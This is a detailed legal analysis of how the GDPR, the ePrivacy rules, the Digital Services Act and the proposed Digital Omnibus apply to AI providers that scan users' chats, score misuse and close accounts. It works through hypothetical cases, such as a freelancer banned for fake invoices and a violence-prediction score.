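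The CJEU held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because CK would not understand it. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far the result would have changed if the person's data had been different. It also linked the explanation to Article 22(3), because people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand.

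The Court held that a company does not have to reveal its algorithm to the customer, but cannot decide for itself that trade secrecy outweighs the customer's rights. It must give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or the competent court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. A national law may not replace this weighing with a general exclusion for trade secrets, as an Austrian provision did.

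In misuse monitoring, the classifier's weights, training data and instructions may well be trade secrets, but the freelancer's own messages are not, and the rule they supposedly broke is usually public.

Decisions by classifiers built on language models are harder to explain accurately. A provider could ask the model why it flagged a message, but the answer may sound plausible and have little to do with the actual cause. Removing the message and running the calculation again is a better test of whether it affected the result. Describing what the classifier is supposed to do does not explain what it did in the freelancer's case.

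### Do reasons help abusers?

Providers object, with some justification, that detailed reasons teach people how to avoid detection. A fraudster who learns that an account closes after the tenth flag can stop at nine and open another. Even a list of flagged messages helps somewhat, because it shows which messages got through. The Court's suggestion of telling users how different data would have changed the outcome is especially awkward here, because it comes close to telling them what to write to avoid a ban.

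The risk of helping users evade detection justifies withholding some details, but not withholding the reasons altogether. Preventing evasion is also different from protecting a trade secret. Article 23 of the GDPR lets legislators restrict the right of access in order to prevent crime, but only by law, and a provider's own security policy is not a law. Where the details really are trade secrets, the provider can withhold them from the user but must be ready to show them to an authority or a court.

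A notice to the freelancer could say quite a lot without giving away the threshold:

> On 12 November 2026, our software closed your account for repeated breaches of our rule against fraud. No employee read your messages first. Between June and November, the software flagged nine of your messages because you asked for invoices in the names of other businesses. We have attached the messages, with dates. Each flag raised a misuse score for your account, and recent flags counted for more. The score did not use your location, your payment history or any other messages. Without these nine messages, your account would have stayed open. If we have misunderstood your work, for example because these businesses are your clients, you can reply by 12 December. An employee who can reopen the account will read your reply and the messages in context, and will explain the result. You can download your chats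 and files in the meantime. You can also complain to your data protection authority or go to court.

The notice leaves out the threshold, the weight of each flag and the classifier's instructions, so a guilty user learns mainly that the provider noticed the fake invoices. An innocent freelancer can still respond, perhaps by sending a contract that shows they do the bookkeeping for those businesses.

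When an organised group tests the system with dozens of accounts, the provider might describe the messages by type and period instead of attaching them all. It should have evidence of such testing in each case, because otherwise every user would get the vaguer notice. The Digital Services Act has its own rules on notices and complaints, which may require more. A good notice does not make the closure lawful if none of the three exceptions applies.

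### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The contract exception may soon widen. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026.

The Commission wants to reword Article 22 so that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations that are now exceptions. The contract exception would apply even if someone could have made the decision by other means.

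Critics have focused on the first change. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, writes that the Commission wants to move away from a general ban. A rule that allows something "only" in three situations still forbids it in all others, but their concern is understandable because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and may be more generous with a list of permissions. The new wording on contracts matters more for Case B.

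Under the Commission's proposed wording, the freelancer in Case B could no longer defeat the contract exception just by showing that an employee could have made the decision. That would make the case harder for the freelancer to win, but they could still argue that closing the account was unnecessary because a suspension would have been enough. The provider would also still have to show that the ban was necessary for the contract at all.

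The Council, which represents the member states, resisted the change of structure early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the change. In the Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Presidency said its new text preserved both the prohibition, with limited exemptions, and the individual's right. The clarification about contracts was in Recital 38, which said a decision can be necessary even if automation is not the only way to make it.

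*Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a letter in the German parliament's lobby register that supported the Commission's version, complained that the Council's text was practically the same as the current Article 22. That underestimates Recital 38. A recital cannot override an article, but "necessary" is vague enough that a court could use the recital to interpret it. If it did, it would probably give less weight to the availability of human review.

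Under the same recital, companies should use the least intrusive of equally effective *automated* solutions. An automatic suspension is an automated solution, so the freelancer could cite the recital too. The Council of the EU's draft mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept these points. It also restated the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision, as well as the stricter rule for sensitive data.

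The member states did not adopt the June draft. The Czech industry association AAVIT reports in its *Digital Omnibus* that the item came off the agenda after a group led by Germany asked for more time. Ambassadors agreed on a mandate on 21 October 2026 (ST 14756/2026). *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the late changes included stronger protection for trade secrets and a Commission report on whether small companies' obligations are proportionate. If Article 22 did not change after June, the Council's position would help the provider in Case B slightly less than the Commission's.

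| Version | Rule | Effect on Case B |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Prohibition with three exceptions | Closure probably unlawful, because suspension and human review would have been enough |
| Commission, November 2025 | Permission in the same three situations; for contracts, it does not matter whether a human could have decided | Provider's case improves, but it must still show that closure was necessary |
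| Council, drafts of April and June 2026 | Prohibition stays; a recital says automation need not be the only option | Similar, but the provider relies on a recital |
| Parliament | No position yet | None so far |

Another proposed change could affect the right to an explanation. The Commission wants to let companies refuse or charge for an access request if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A provider might try this against a freelancer who wants the flagged messages in order to sue for lost income. The Council's June draft refers instead to an abusive intention that the company can demonstrate, and gives the example of someone who requests access in order to demand compensation afterwards. A provider might argue that this describes the freelancer's lawsuit. But a freelancer who wants the messages in order to contest a ban is using a right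 that Article 22 grants.

Parliament has not yet settled its position. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which the privacy organisation noyb analysed in its *Ranking*. Rijo reports that noyb rated 248 of the centre-right EPP group's amendments as weakening privacy. Individual amendments are weak evidence of the final position, since many will fail or be absorbed into compromises.

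Parliament and the Council can start negotiating only once Parliament has a position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. The heads of government had asked for an agreement before the end of 2026, which is no longer realistic on that timetable. Rudl also notes that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text. Until a new law takes effect, a provider that closes an account automatically has to justify it under the current Article 22.

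## The lawful ground for scanning and scoring private conversations

Software that scans a chat uses personal data even if it finds nothing and the user never notices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions with significant effects, but Article 6 requires a lawful ground for every use of personal data, including reading a message, scoring it and storing the score. The provider therefore needs a ground for the scan even in Case A, where the assistant only refuses a request.

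Article 6(1) lists six grounds. Consent is as poor a basis for monitoring as it is for automated bans. Two others cover threats to someone's life and tasks in the public interest. That leaves a contract with the user, a legal obligation and the provider's legitimate interest.

In the consultation draft of *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) called legitimate interest the most suitable ground for online services to search for illegal content on their own initiative, because no law requires these searches. It adopted the final version of *Guidelines 3/2025* (2026) on 17 September 2026. The EDPB (2026) reports that it added a paragraph on the lawful ground after the consultation, in which respondents had welcomed the use of legitimate interest. The guidelines concern services under the Digital Services Act, which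 may not cover every chat with an assistant, but Article 6 of the GDPR sets the same test whether or not the Act applies.

That test has three steps. The interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

### Scanning every chat

In *Asociaţia de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (C-708/18), a 2019 case about security cameras in a Romanian apartment building, the CJEU held that a legitimate interest must be real and current, not hypothetical. The building had already had burglaries, and providers can likewise point to the fraud and malware they find on their services. The GDPR's recitals also mention fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests.

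In its draft, the EDPB also accepts an interest in protecting a service's users from illegal content, particularly where the content can reach the public. Most chats with an assistant never reach the public, so a provider has a better argument if it names the harm it wants to prevent, such as phishing emails that a user writes with the assistant and sends to other people. Passing data to the police is a separate purpose that needs its own justification.

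For the second step, the Court asked in the Romanian case whether the cameras could run only at night, or blur areas that did not need surveillance. A provider can similarly limit its scanning by checking each message as it arrives, keeping no result unless the software flags the message, and not scanning old chats. Relying on complaints would be less intrusive but would hardly work, because the user is not talking to another person who could report them. Checking only a sample would miss most dangerous requests. It is therefore plausibly necessary to scan every message, but not to keep a score for each one.

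The third step, the balancing test, is less clear-cut. People tell assistants things they might not tell a friend, some users are children, and the software scans everyone's messages to find a few offenders. The EDPB warns in its draft that even a low error rate can produce many errors on a large service. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Data Protection Board publishes draft guidelines on legitimate interest*, the Board has also cautioned that security tools may analyse communications intrusively and on a large scale, which affects the balance. CIPL (2024), a think tank with corporate members, objected that the Board read the recitals on fraud and security too restrictively and asked for more flexibility as threats evolve.

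CIPL's point supports changing the classifiers when criminals change their methods, but it does not make the messages less private. The provider's strongest argument is that a scan that raises no flag has almost no consequences for the user. Users' reasonable expectations also matter. Someone who asks for a bomb recipe can expect software to flag it, but someone who describes a divorce may not expect an employee to read about it. Routine scanning probably passes the test if it is automatic, leaves few records and is clearly explained.

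If a provider relies on legitimate interest, Article 21 lets users object on grounds relating to their particular situation. The provider must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests. It can probably show such grounds for a basic scan, since otherwise any user could switch off the safeguards by objecting. This would be harder for an optional measure, such as a risk score covering several months.

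### Scoring a user's mood over months

The model in Case D, which predicts violence from a user's mood and interests, is harder to justify. Preventing violence is a worthy aim, and Article 6(1)(f) also covers the interests of third parties, such as potential victims. But the interest must be more than hypothetical, and nothing this user has written points to a victim or a plan.

Case D is even weaker on necessity. According to the National Law Review's summary of the EDPB's advice on fraud prevention, a company should specify the type of fraud it wants to prevent and the data it needs for that. By analogy, a provider would have to specify the kind of violence it expects and explain why knowing that a user is gloomy in the evenings helps to predict it.

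Predicting who will commit an attack is also difficult because attacks are rare. Suppose that ten of a million users will commit one. A model that recognises nine of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else will flag about 10,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 will be a future attacker. A provider might still use such a model to decide whom to offer a crisis line, but its flags are a poor reason to monitor 10,000 people more closely.

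The balance also favours the user in Case D. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, the CJEU gave weight to the feeling of continuous monitoring that Facebook's extensive data collection could cause. A hidden score based on months of conversation could cause the same feeling, and people who fear being scored may stop talking about their distress. Case D therefore probably fails the legitimate interest test, even if the crime-prediction ban does not cover private companies.

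The freelancer's score in Case B is easier to defend because it counts specific messages that the software flagged as breaches of a published rule. Repeated flags can also distinguish a fraudster from someone who wrote one clumsy prompt. The score still needs an expiry date, and the provider should remove flags that turn out to be wrong.

### Contracts and legal duties as alternatives

A provider might prefer to argue that monitoring is necessary for its contract with the user, because users can't use Article 21 to object to processing on that ground. But misuse scoring probably fails the CJEU's strict test of contractual necessity. The contract ground also covers only parties to the contract, whereas legitimate interest can also cover other people whose data the software scans, such as a colleague whose email the user pastes in.

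Legal obligation is a stronger ground where a specific duty exists, such as an authority's valid order concerning a particular user. The EDPB's draft requires such a duty to be clear, precise and foreseeable, and the law must state when the provider may use personal data. EU law also forbids general obligations on intermediary services to monitor what they store. Under Recital 56 of the Digital Services Act, the Act provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible criminal offences. A general duty to reduce risk is therefore a doubtful ground for reading everyone's chats. Claiming a duty to predict who will offend could also bring the provider within the AI Act's crime-prediction ban.

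### Health, politics and sexuality

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits any use of sensitive data, not only in automated decisions, unless one of the article's exceptions applies. A provider needs one of these exceptions as well as a ground under Article 6, and legitimate interest is not an Article 9 exception.

On a strict reading, the GDPR's Article 9 prohibition on processing sensitive data affects almost all scanning. The CJEU held in *Meta Platforms* that it applies whether or not the company is trying to obtain sensitive information. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9. A provider does not know what a message contains until its software has scanned it, and among millions of chats some will certainly mention an illness or an affair.

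According to the EDPB, one respondent to its consultation argued that applying Article 9 to incidental processing could hinder the protection of users and the removal of illegal content. The alternative reading limits Article 9 to systems that look for sensitive information, infer it or use it against someone. Under that reading, Article 9 would not cover a malware classifier that happens to process a sentence about diabetes.

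The Court has sometimes applied the prohibition flexibly. In *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 case about Google's search results, it held that the prohibition applies to search engines only within the limits of their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. Google therefore had to examine sensitive results when someone asked for their removal, but did not have to check the whole web in advance. An AI provider controls its own classifiers much more than Google controls other people's websites, so the two situations are only partly comparable.

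If Article 9 does apply, the exceptions fit scanning badly:

- Explicit consent raises the same problems as it does for automated bans, and a user cannot give it for a friend whose depression they describe.
- The exception for information that people have manifestly made public does not cover a private chat.
- The exception for legal claims can justify keeping a flagged chat for a dispute, but not scanning all the others.
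- The exception for a substantial public interest fits the purpose best, but it requires an EU or national law with safeguards.

The EDPB strengthened the last of these arguments in 2026, when it recognised content moderation as a substantial public interest in its final guidelines. It did so in the section on acting on notices about illegal content, where it also linked the Digital Services Act's safeguards to the law-based exception in Article 22(2)(b). This may help hosting services defend some automated decisions on notices. It helps less with a voluntary scan of private chats, because the Act does not specify how far a company may use personal data for one.

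National law could fill the gap. The United Kingdom, now outside the EU, has a specific condition for using sensitive data to prevent or detect unlawful acts. Section 51 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 allows regulations to authorise processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but no such regulation appears to cover AI assistants. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add an exception for residual sensitive data in the development and operation of AI. That exception seems better suited to stray details in training data than to monitoring that processes users' new sensitive disclosures every day.

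Article 9 is therefore the weakest point in the legal case for routine scanning. The narrower reading is more sensible, because the strict reading would make it hard to offer any assistant that refuses dangerous requests, but the wording of *Meta Platforms* favours the strict reading. Case D fails under both readings if the model infers a mental health condition, because the monitoring then works partly by inferring sensitive information.

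### Is a flag data about a criminal offence?

Article 10 restricts the use of personal data relating to "criminal convictions and offences". Private companies may process such data only under the control of official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with appropriate safeguards. Whether a provider's private suspicion counts as offence data is disputed.

The broad reading of Article 10 relies on its purpose. In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (C-439/19), a 2021 case about penalty points for drivers, the CJEU explained that the article gives extra protection to data about criminal convictions and offences because disclosing it can stigmatise people. A company's note that a user is "planning a massacre" can stigmatise the user without a conviction, and the user has had no trial in which to answer it. In *GC and Others*, the Court had already held that information about criminal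 proceedings is covered even if the proceedings do not establish that the person committed the offence.

One argument for the narrow reading is that both cases involved official proceedings or penalties. Another is that Article 10 mentions offences alongside convictions and "related security measures", which are matters for the state. If every private suspicion were offence data, a shopkeeper would need legal authorisation to write down that a customer had probably stolen a bottle of wine. The Court of Justice has not decided whether a suspicion that exists only in a company's records counts as offence data.

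Dutch law offers a middle position. In 2009, under the law that preceded the GDPR, the Dutch Supreme Court held that information counts as offence data only if the facts are concrete enough to support a finding that someone committed an offence, which requires more than a reasonable suspicion. A classifier's score of 0.9 for violent intent does not meet that test, but a reviewed file with explicit messages about a forged invoice may well meet it. This approach is the most convincing for misuse monitoring because it protects people from privately kept criminal records without treating every false alarm as such a record.

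If a flag does count as offence data, the result depends on the country:

| Country | What national law allows |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | Companies may process offence data to protect themselves against offences committed, or expected on the basis of facts, against them or their staff; other uses generally need another legal exception or a licence |
| Ireland | Section 55 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lists several situations, including explicit consent and preventing injury to another person |
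| France | Companies may process offence data to prepare or pursue legal action, for example as a victim |

The Dutch rule would help a provider in Case B if the freelancer had defrauded the provider itself. It would hardly help in Case C, because the planned attack targets strangers. The Irish rule fits Case C much better because it covers injury to others. Providers that serve Europe through an Irish subsidiary will rely on it, but it is less clear that Irish law alone applies to a user in Amsterdam.

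Article 10 gives the user in Case D little protection. The article is more likely to apply when the provider has more evidence of an offence, and in Case D there is none. The user has to rely on Articles 6 and 9 instead.

### Confidentiality and a conversation with a machine

Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive prohibits listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the consent of the users concerned, unless a law permits it. Since December 2020 it has covered messaging and web-based email as well as telephone calls. A company's legitimate interest is not an exception, so a service covered by this rule has far less freedom to scan messages than one subject only to the GDPR.

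A chat with an AI assistant probably doesn't count as use of an interpersonal communications service, which EU telecoms law defines as one that enables a direct exchange between a finite number of persons, who choose the recipients. When someone writes to ChatGPT, OpenAI receives the message and generates the answer rather than passing the message on to another person, so it resembles the person at the other end of a telephone line more than the telephone company. A third party who taps the connection still violates the user's confidentiality, but OpenAI, as the intended recipient, does not intercept a message by reading it.

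The Directive's definition of a communication requires an electronic communications service to carry the exchange, even though it refers to "parties" rather than persons. The opposing argument relies on that wording and on users' experience of the chat as private correspondence. But a court would not have to broaden the telecoms definition to protect users, because the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life whatever the category of service, and the court could weigh the intimacy of the chat in the Article 6 balancing test.

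The answer can change when an assistant joins a conversation between people. In a group chat, the provider carries messages from one person to another, which is much closer to what a messaging service does. The provider might avoid the confidentiality rule if the group chat is only a minor feature closely tied to another service. That exclusion is less likely to cover an assistant inside an existing messaging app. Scanning on the user's phone can also raise an issue under Article 5(3) of the Directive, which restricts access to information on a user's device.

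Encrypted messengers are the hardest case. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the intended recipient can read a message, not the company that carries it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) recommends processing such messages on the user's device where possible. If a model elsewhere has to process them, it should use the content only to fulfil that user's requests. Users don't request misuse scanning, so an assistant that follows this advice could do little of it outside the user's device.

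### The exemption for detecting child abuse material

The confidentiality rule has a temporary exemption for services that voluntarily search for child sexual abuse material. An earlier version expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced the next day that they would continue voluntary detection, as PPC Land's *Google lost EU legal cover to scan for child abuse images* (2026) reports.

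The gap lasted almost four months. The Council approved a new exemption on 23 July, and the EU published it as Regulation 2026/1881 on 28 July, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026). It applies until 3 April 2028.

The final text from the Council of the EU sets strict conditions for the exemption, which does not cover audio or end-to-end encrypted communications. Companies must assess the impact of their technology and consult the data protection authority, with a transition period for some tools already in use. A human must confirm newly discovered material and suspected grooming before the company reports them. Software that scans text may detect patterns pointing to abuse, but it must not be able to deduce the substance of the messages.

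The last condition would be a serious obstacle for AI providers. A language model such as Claude is useful as a classifier because it can interpret what someone means. If the confidentiality rule covered an assistant's group chats, the provider could still compare images with known illegal files, but it would struggle to bring a language model within the exemption. The exemption also does not cover searches for fraud, malware or planned attacks, so the provider would need consent or another law to permit them.

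Companies that use the exemption must also comply with the GDPR. Under Recital 14, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), the exemption lifts parts of the ePrivacy confidentiality rule but does not provide a lawful ground for using personal data. A messaging company therefore needs both the exemption and a lawful ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, while the provider of an assistant outside the ePrivacy rule needs only the lawful ground.

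Negotiations on permanent rules were still open at the start of December 2026. Parliament wants surveillance to be targeted and approved by a judge, but the Commission and the Council disagree, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that the negotiators have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content but have not settled whether voluntary scanning may cover new material and grooming. Their next meeting is due on 8 December.

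### Who reads flagged chats, and how long they last

Under Article 13 of the GDPR, a provider must tell users why it scans their chats, which legal ground it relies on, how long it keeps the data and who receives it. If the ground is legitimate interest, the provider must name that interest. Users would not learn from a sentence about "improving and protecting our services" that software checks their messages for violent intent and that an employee may then read them.

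*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, September 2026) describes a different kind of human reading, in which OpenAI pays contractors to rate the assistant's answers in real conversations. The contractors do not see usernames, but they may see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Asked where it had told users about this, OpenAI replied only after publication, pointing to a help page.

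That programme concerned quality, not misuse, and a provider has to explain each purpose. Constantin also cites *EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 judgment in which the CJEU held that the duty to inform applies when a company collects the data and depends on whether the company itself can identify the person. Hiding users' names from reviewers is therefore a useful safeguard, but the provider must still tell users that people may read their chats.

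Misuse reviewers usually need more context than people who rate answers. To distinguish a threat from a line in a novel, they may have to read the whole conversation, including details of the user's health or family. The provider can still hide the user's name until reviewers need it, show them only the relevant chats, record who viewed each chat and require confidentiality. If a contractor outside the EU does the work, the GDPR's rules on processors and international transfers also apply.

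No data protection authority appears to have published a decision on misuse monitoring of AI assistant users. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis, according to Constantin. That case was not about misuse monitoring, and OpenAI contested the fine. Providers therefore have to rely on general case law and guidelines.

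The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping flagged chats, only the principle that a company may keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires. The published periods differ widely:

| Data | Period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: text of a chat flagged as a violation | Up to two years |
| Anthropic: classification scores of such a chat | Up to seven years |
| OpenAI: abuse-monitoring logs for developers, as documented in 2025 | 30 days by default, with exceptions |
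| Messaging services using the child abuse exemption: data on suspected abuse | As long as strictly necessary, at most 12 months |

The 12-month limit does not bind an assistant outside the ePrivacy rule, but it is an awkward comparison for Anthropic. EU legislators considered one year the longest justifiable period for keeping data on suspected child abuse, one of the most serious forms of misuse. A provider that keeps data on ordinary violations for twice as long should be able to explain why, perhaps with evidence that banned users often return in the second year.

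Keeping a named user's score for seven years is even harder to justify, unless the user is still under a ban or in a dispute with the provider. In a second SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (C-26/22 and C-64/22), the CJEU held that a credit agency could not keep information about a person's discharge from debt for longer than the public insolvency register did. The agency had kept it for three years, while the register kept it for six months. The rule does not carry over directly, because no public register of misuse flags exists, but the Court gave considerable weight to a person's chance of a fresh start. A provider might still keep anonymous statistics for seven years to measure its classifiers.

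## Duties to look for misuse and to explain sanctions

Providers scan chats largely by choice, but two EU laws now put pressure on them to do so. The Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges very large services, which have included ChatGPT since 31 August 2026, to find and reduce the risks they create. The AI Act places a similar duty on companies that make the most capable models. If either law required a provider to scan every user, the provider could rely on a legal obligation under the GDPR instead of legitimate interest. The DSA also requires providers to give some users reasons for restricting them, but which users depends on what kind of service an AI assistant is.

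### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results in any format. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web", so it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

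The strictest tier of the DSA starts at 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function in the six months to March 2026. Search Engine Journal points out that this figure comes from the company, not from the Commission's announcement. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September.

According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has four months from the notification, until January 2027, to comply with the additional duties. Article 34 requires it to assess the "systemic risks" that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. These include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on minors, mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Article 35 requires it to take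 reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce those risks. Independent auditors check the company's compliance every year.

OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Slaughter and May (2026) expect this to be harder for AI companies than for older platforms, because models and features change so quickly. For example, OpenAI's new limits on users who show warning signs of violence affect public security, mental well-being and privacy, so the first assessment should include them, provided that the designation covers ordinary chats.

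### Does the designation cover the conversation?

On the narrow view, the DSA does not cover most of what users discuss with ChatGPT. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico reporting that the EU's decision leaves ChatGPT's conversations largely uncovered. The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the user then discusses with ChatGPT whom to vote for.

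The legal scholar Joan Barata had already argued in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. Recital 15 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) also supports this position, because it limits the Act's rules to those of a company's services that the Act covers.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are less sure that the conversation falls outside the strictest tier. They note that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and that Article 34 covers a service's "related systems", which could include the chat function. They compare the designation with that of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social networking, not its messaging. That comparison seems to favor the narrow view, because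 it shows that a single app can be only partly in the strictest tier.

The better argument for wider coverage is that ChatGPT automatically determines when to search the web, so a single conversation can move in and out of search several times. If a user plans an attack over ten messages and three of them trigger a search, nobody could assess the risk by reading only those three. OpenAI will therefore probably have to assess the chat function at least where it works together with search. Whether the duties also cover conversations that never use search is still unsettled.

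The reasoning extends beyond ChatGPT. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* notes that providers of other assistants with live web search will be studying the decision closely. Claude can also search the web, so Anthropic may be running a search engine in the Commission's sense. The duties in Articles 34 and 35 would apply only if the Commission designated that search engine as very large.

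### Is a saved chat a hosted file?

A separate dispute concerns hosting services, which store information provided by users at their request. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one:

1. The user writes the prompt, and so provides the information.
2. ChatGPT stores it, which lets the user reopen the chat, continue it or share it.
3. Anyone who uses a service that works this way implicitly requests the storage. Recital 14 of the DSA demands a "direct request" only for making information public, so an implicit request is enough for storing it.

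Lorente and Gardhouse also report the opposing view of the legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that users of such models request information but hardly provide it, because the model produces the text. Hacker's group added that a host must stay neutral towards what it stores, and that a company interferes far more by generating content than by promoting its users' posts. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT's answers are not hosted content, but maintain that users' prompts are.

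Another objection is that an AI assistant may not be a hosting service just because it stores data. Under the definition in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), a hosting service is one "consisting of" storage. A website for filing tax returns also saves what people type, yet few lawyers would call it a hosting service. Recital 29 of the DSA partly answers this objection, since it says that a company can provide an intermediary service as part of another service and that the classification depends solely on technical functions. An assistant's list of saved chats and uploaded files works much like a folder in cloud storage.

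The hosting argument is therefore good for saved chats and files. It is weaker for temporary chats, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days even though the user chose not to save them, and for messages that developers send to a model through their apps without expecting anyone to store them.

An online platform is a hosting service that also makes its users' information available to the public. Private chats do not meet this definition. Lorente and Gardhouse think that chats shared by link do not meet it either, since ChatGPT has no public directory of them. They do consider custom GPTs to be platform content. These are versions of ChatGPT that users build and publish in a searchable catalogue.

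Calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI less protection from liability than Stan suggests. The exemption in Article 6 protects hosting services from liability for information their users provide, and Recital 18 excludes information that comes from the provider itself. OpenAI might therefore be protected for a defamatory prompt in a user's chat history, but probably not for a defamatory answer.

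The duties accumulate with each classification:

| Type of service | Main duties relevant to sanctions |
|---|---|
| Any intermediary service, including a search engine | Explain moderation tools in the terms; apply the rules diligently and proportionately (Article 14) |
| Hosting service | Also accept notices of illegal content (Article 16), give reasons for restrictions (Article 17) and report certain suspected crimes (Article 18) |
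| Online platform | Also handle complaints, with qualified staff involved (Article 20) |
| Very large platform or search engine | Also assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) |

### Reasons for a restriction

Article 17 requires a hosting service to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it restricts a user because the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms. The duty applies when the provider removes content, suspends a service or closes an account. The provider must give the reasons no later than the date the restriction takes effect, if it has the user's electronic contact details. The statement must include the facts the provider relied on, the rule or law concerned, whether software detected the content or made the decision, and how the user can challenge the decision. Providers don't have to give reasons to people who spread deceptive commercial content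 in bulk, which includes many spammers.

Article 17 DSA is wider than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. It applies even if an employee carefully reviewed the case, and it does not require a significant effect. It also protects companies, because the DSA counts legal persons among the recipients of a service. A one-person company that cannot invoke Article 22 GDPR could therefore still demand reasons for losing its account if the service counts as hosting.

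Courts have begun to enforce Article 17. In a separate case about Danny Mekić's hidden account, an Amsterdam judge held in July 2024 that Twitter had also breached this article because its explanation was too vague.

A notice would have to describe the provider's procedure accurately, and a procedure can combine automated and human steps. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 described an automated system that tracked each account's violations and sent warnings that the account might be closed. Trained staff typically found the individual violations by manual review, and a person handled appeals. If OpenAI closed an account under such a system, its notice should specify which steps were automated and which a person took.

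The refusal in Case A does not trigger Article 17, because the user's message stays in the chat history and the assistant only declines to answer it. In Case B, if saved chats make the assistant a hosting service, the provider must give the freelancer reasons for closing the account and say that software closed it.

In Case D, the user has written nothing illegal and broken no rule, so a limit based on their predicted violence does not rest on either of the grounds in Article 17. The provider may not have to explain this limit, although it would have to explain a sanction for a message, where the user could guess the reason much more easily. The user in Case D would have to rely on the GDPR, which requires an explanation of automated decisions mainly when their effects are significant.

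### A complaint that a person must consider

Under Article 20, users of an online platform can complain free of charge for at least six months after a restriction. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, not solely by automated means. This requirement resembles the right to human intervention in the GDPR, but it applies regardless of whether the original decision was automated or how badly it affected the user.

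OpenAI acknowledges in its report for 2025 that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, but does not say whether these include bans for what someone wrote in a private chat. A freelancer who only ever used private chats probably has no such right. If the same freelancer had also published a custom GPT, closing their account would remove them from the platform too, and they could argue that Article 20 covers the closure. The law ties the right to human review to public content because legislators had social networks and marketplaces in mind, though it would be odd for that right to depend on whether someone once published a custom GPT.

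Article 14 is the main protection against unfair sanctions for users of a search engine that is neither a host nor a platform. It requires the provider to have regard to users' fundamental rights when it enforces its terms, but does not entitle users to an individual statement of reasons or a complaint procedure.

### What Articles 7 and 8 protect

A host loses its exemption from liability if it knows about illegal content and fails to act quickly, which could discourage companies from looking for it. Under Article 7, a provider does not lose the exemption solely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently. But if a search finds something illegal, the provider then knows about it and has to act.

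Under Recital 26, a diligent provider should act objectively, proportionately and without discrimination, and take reasonable measures to ensure that its technology makes as few errors as possible. A classifier that regularly flags toxicologists as suspected poisoners might not meet that standard.

Article 7 concerns illegal content, so it does not help a provider that looks for resold accounts or unhappy users. It protects against liability but does not authorise anyone to use personal data. Recital 10 leaves data protection solely to the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive.

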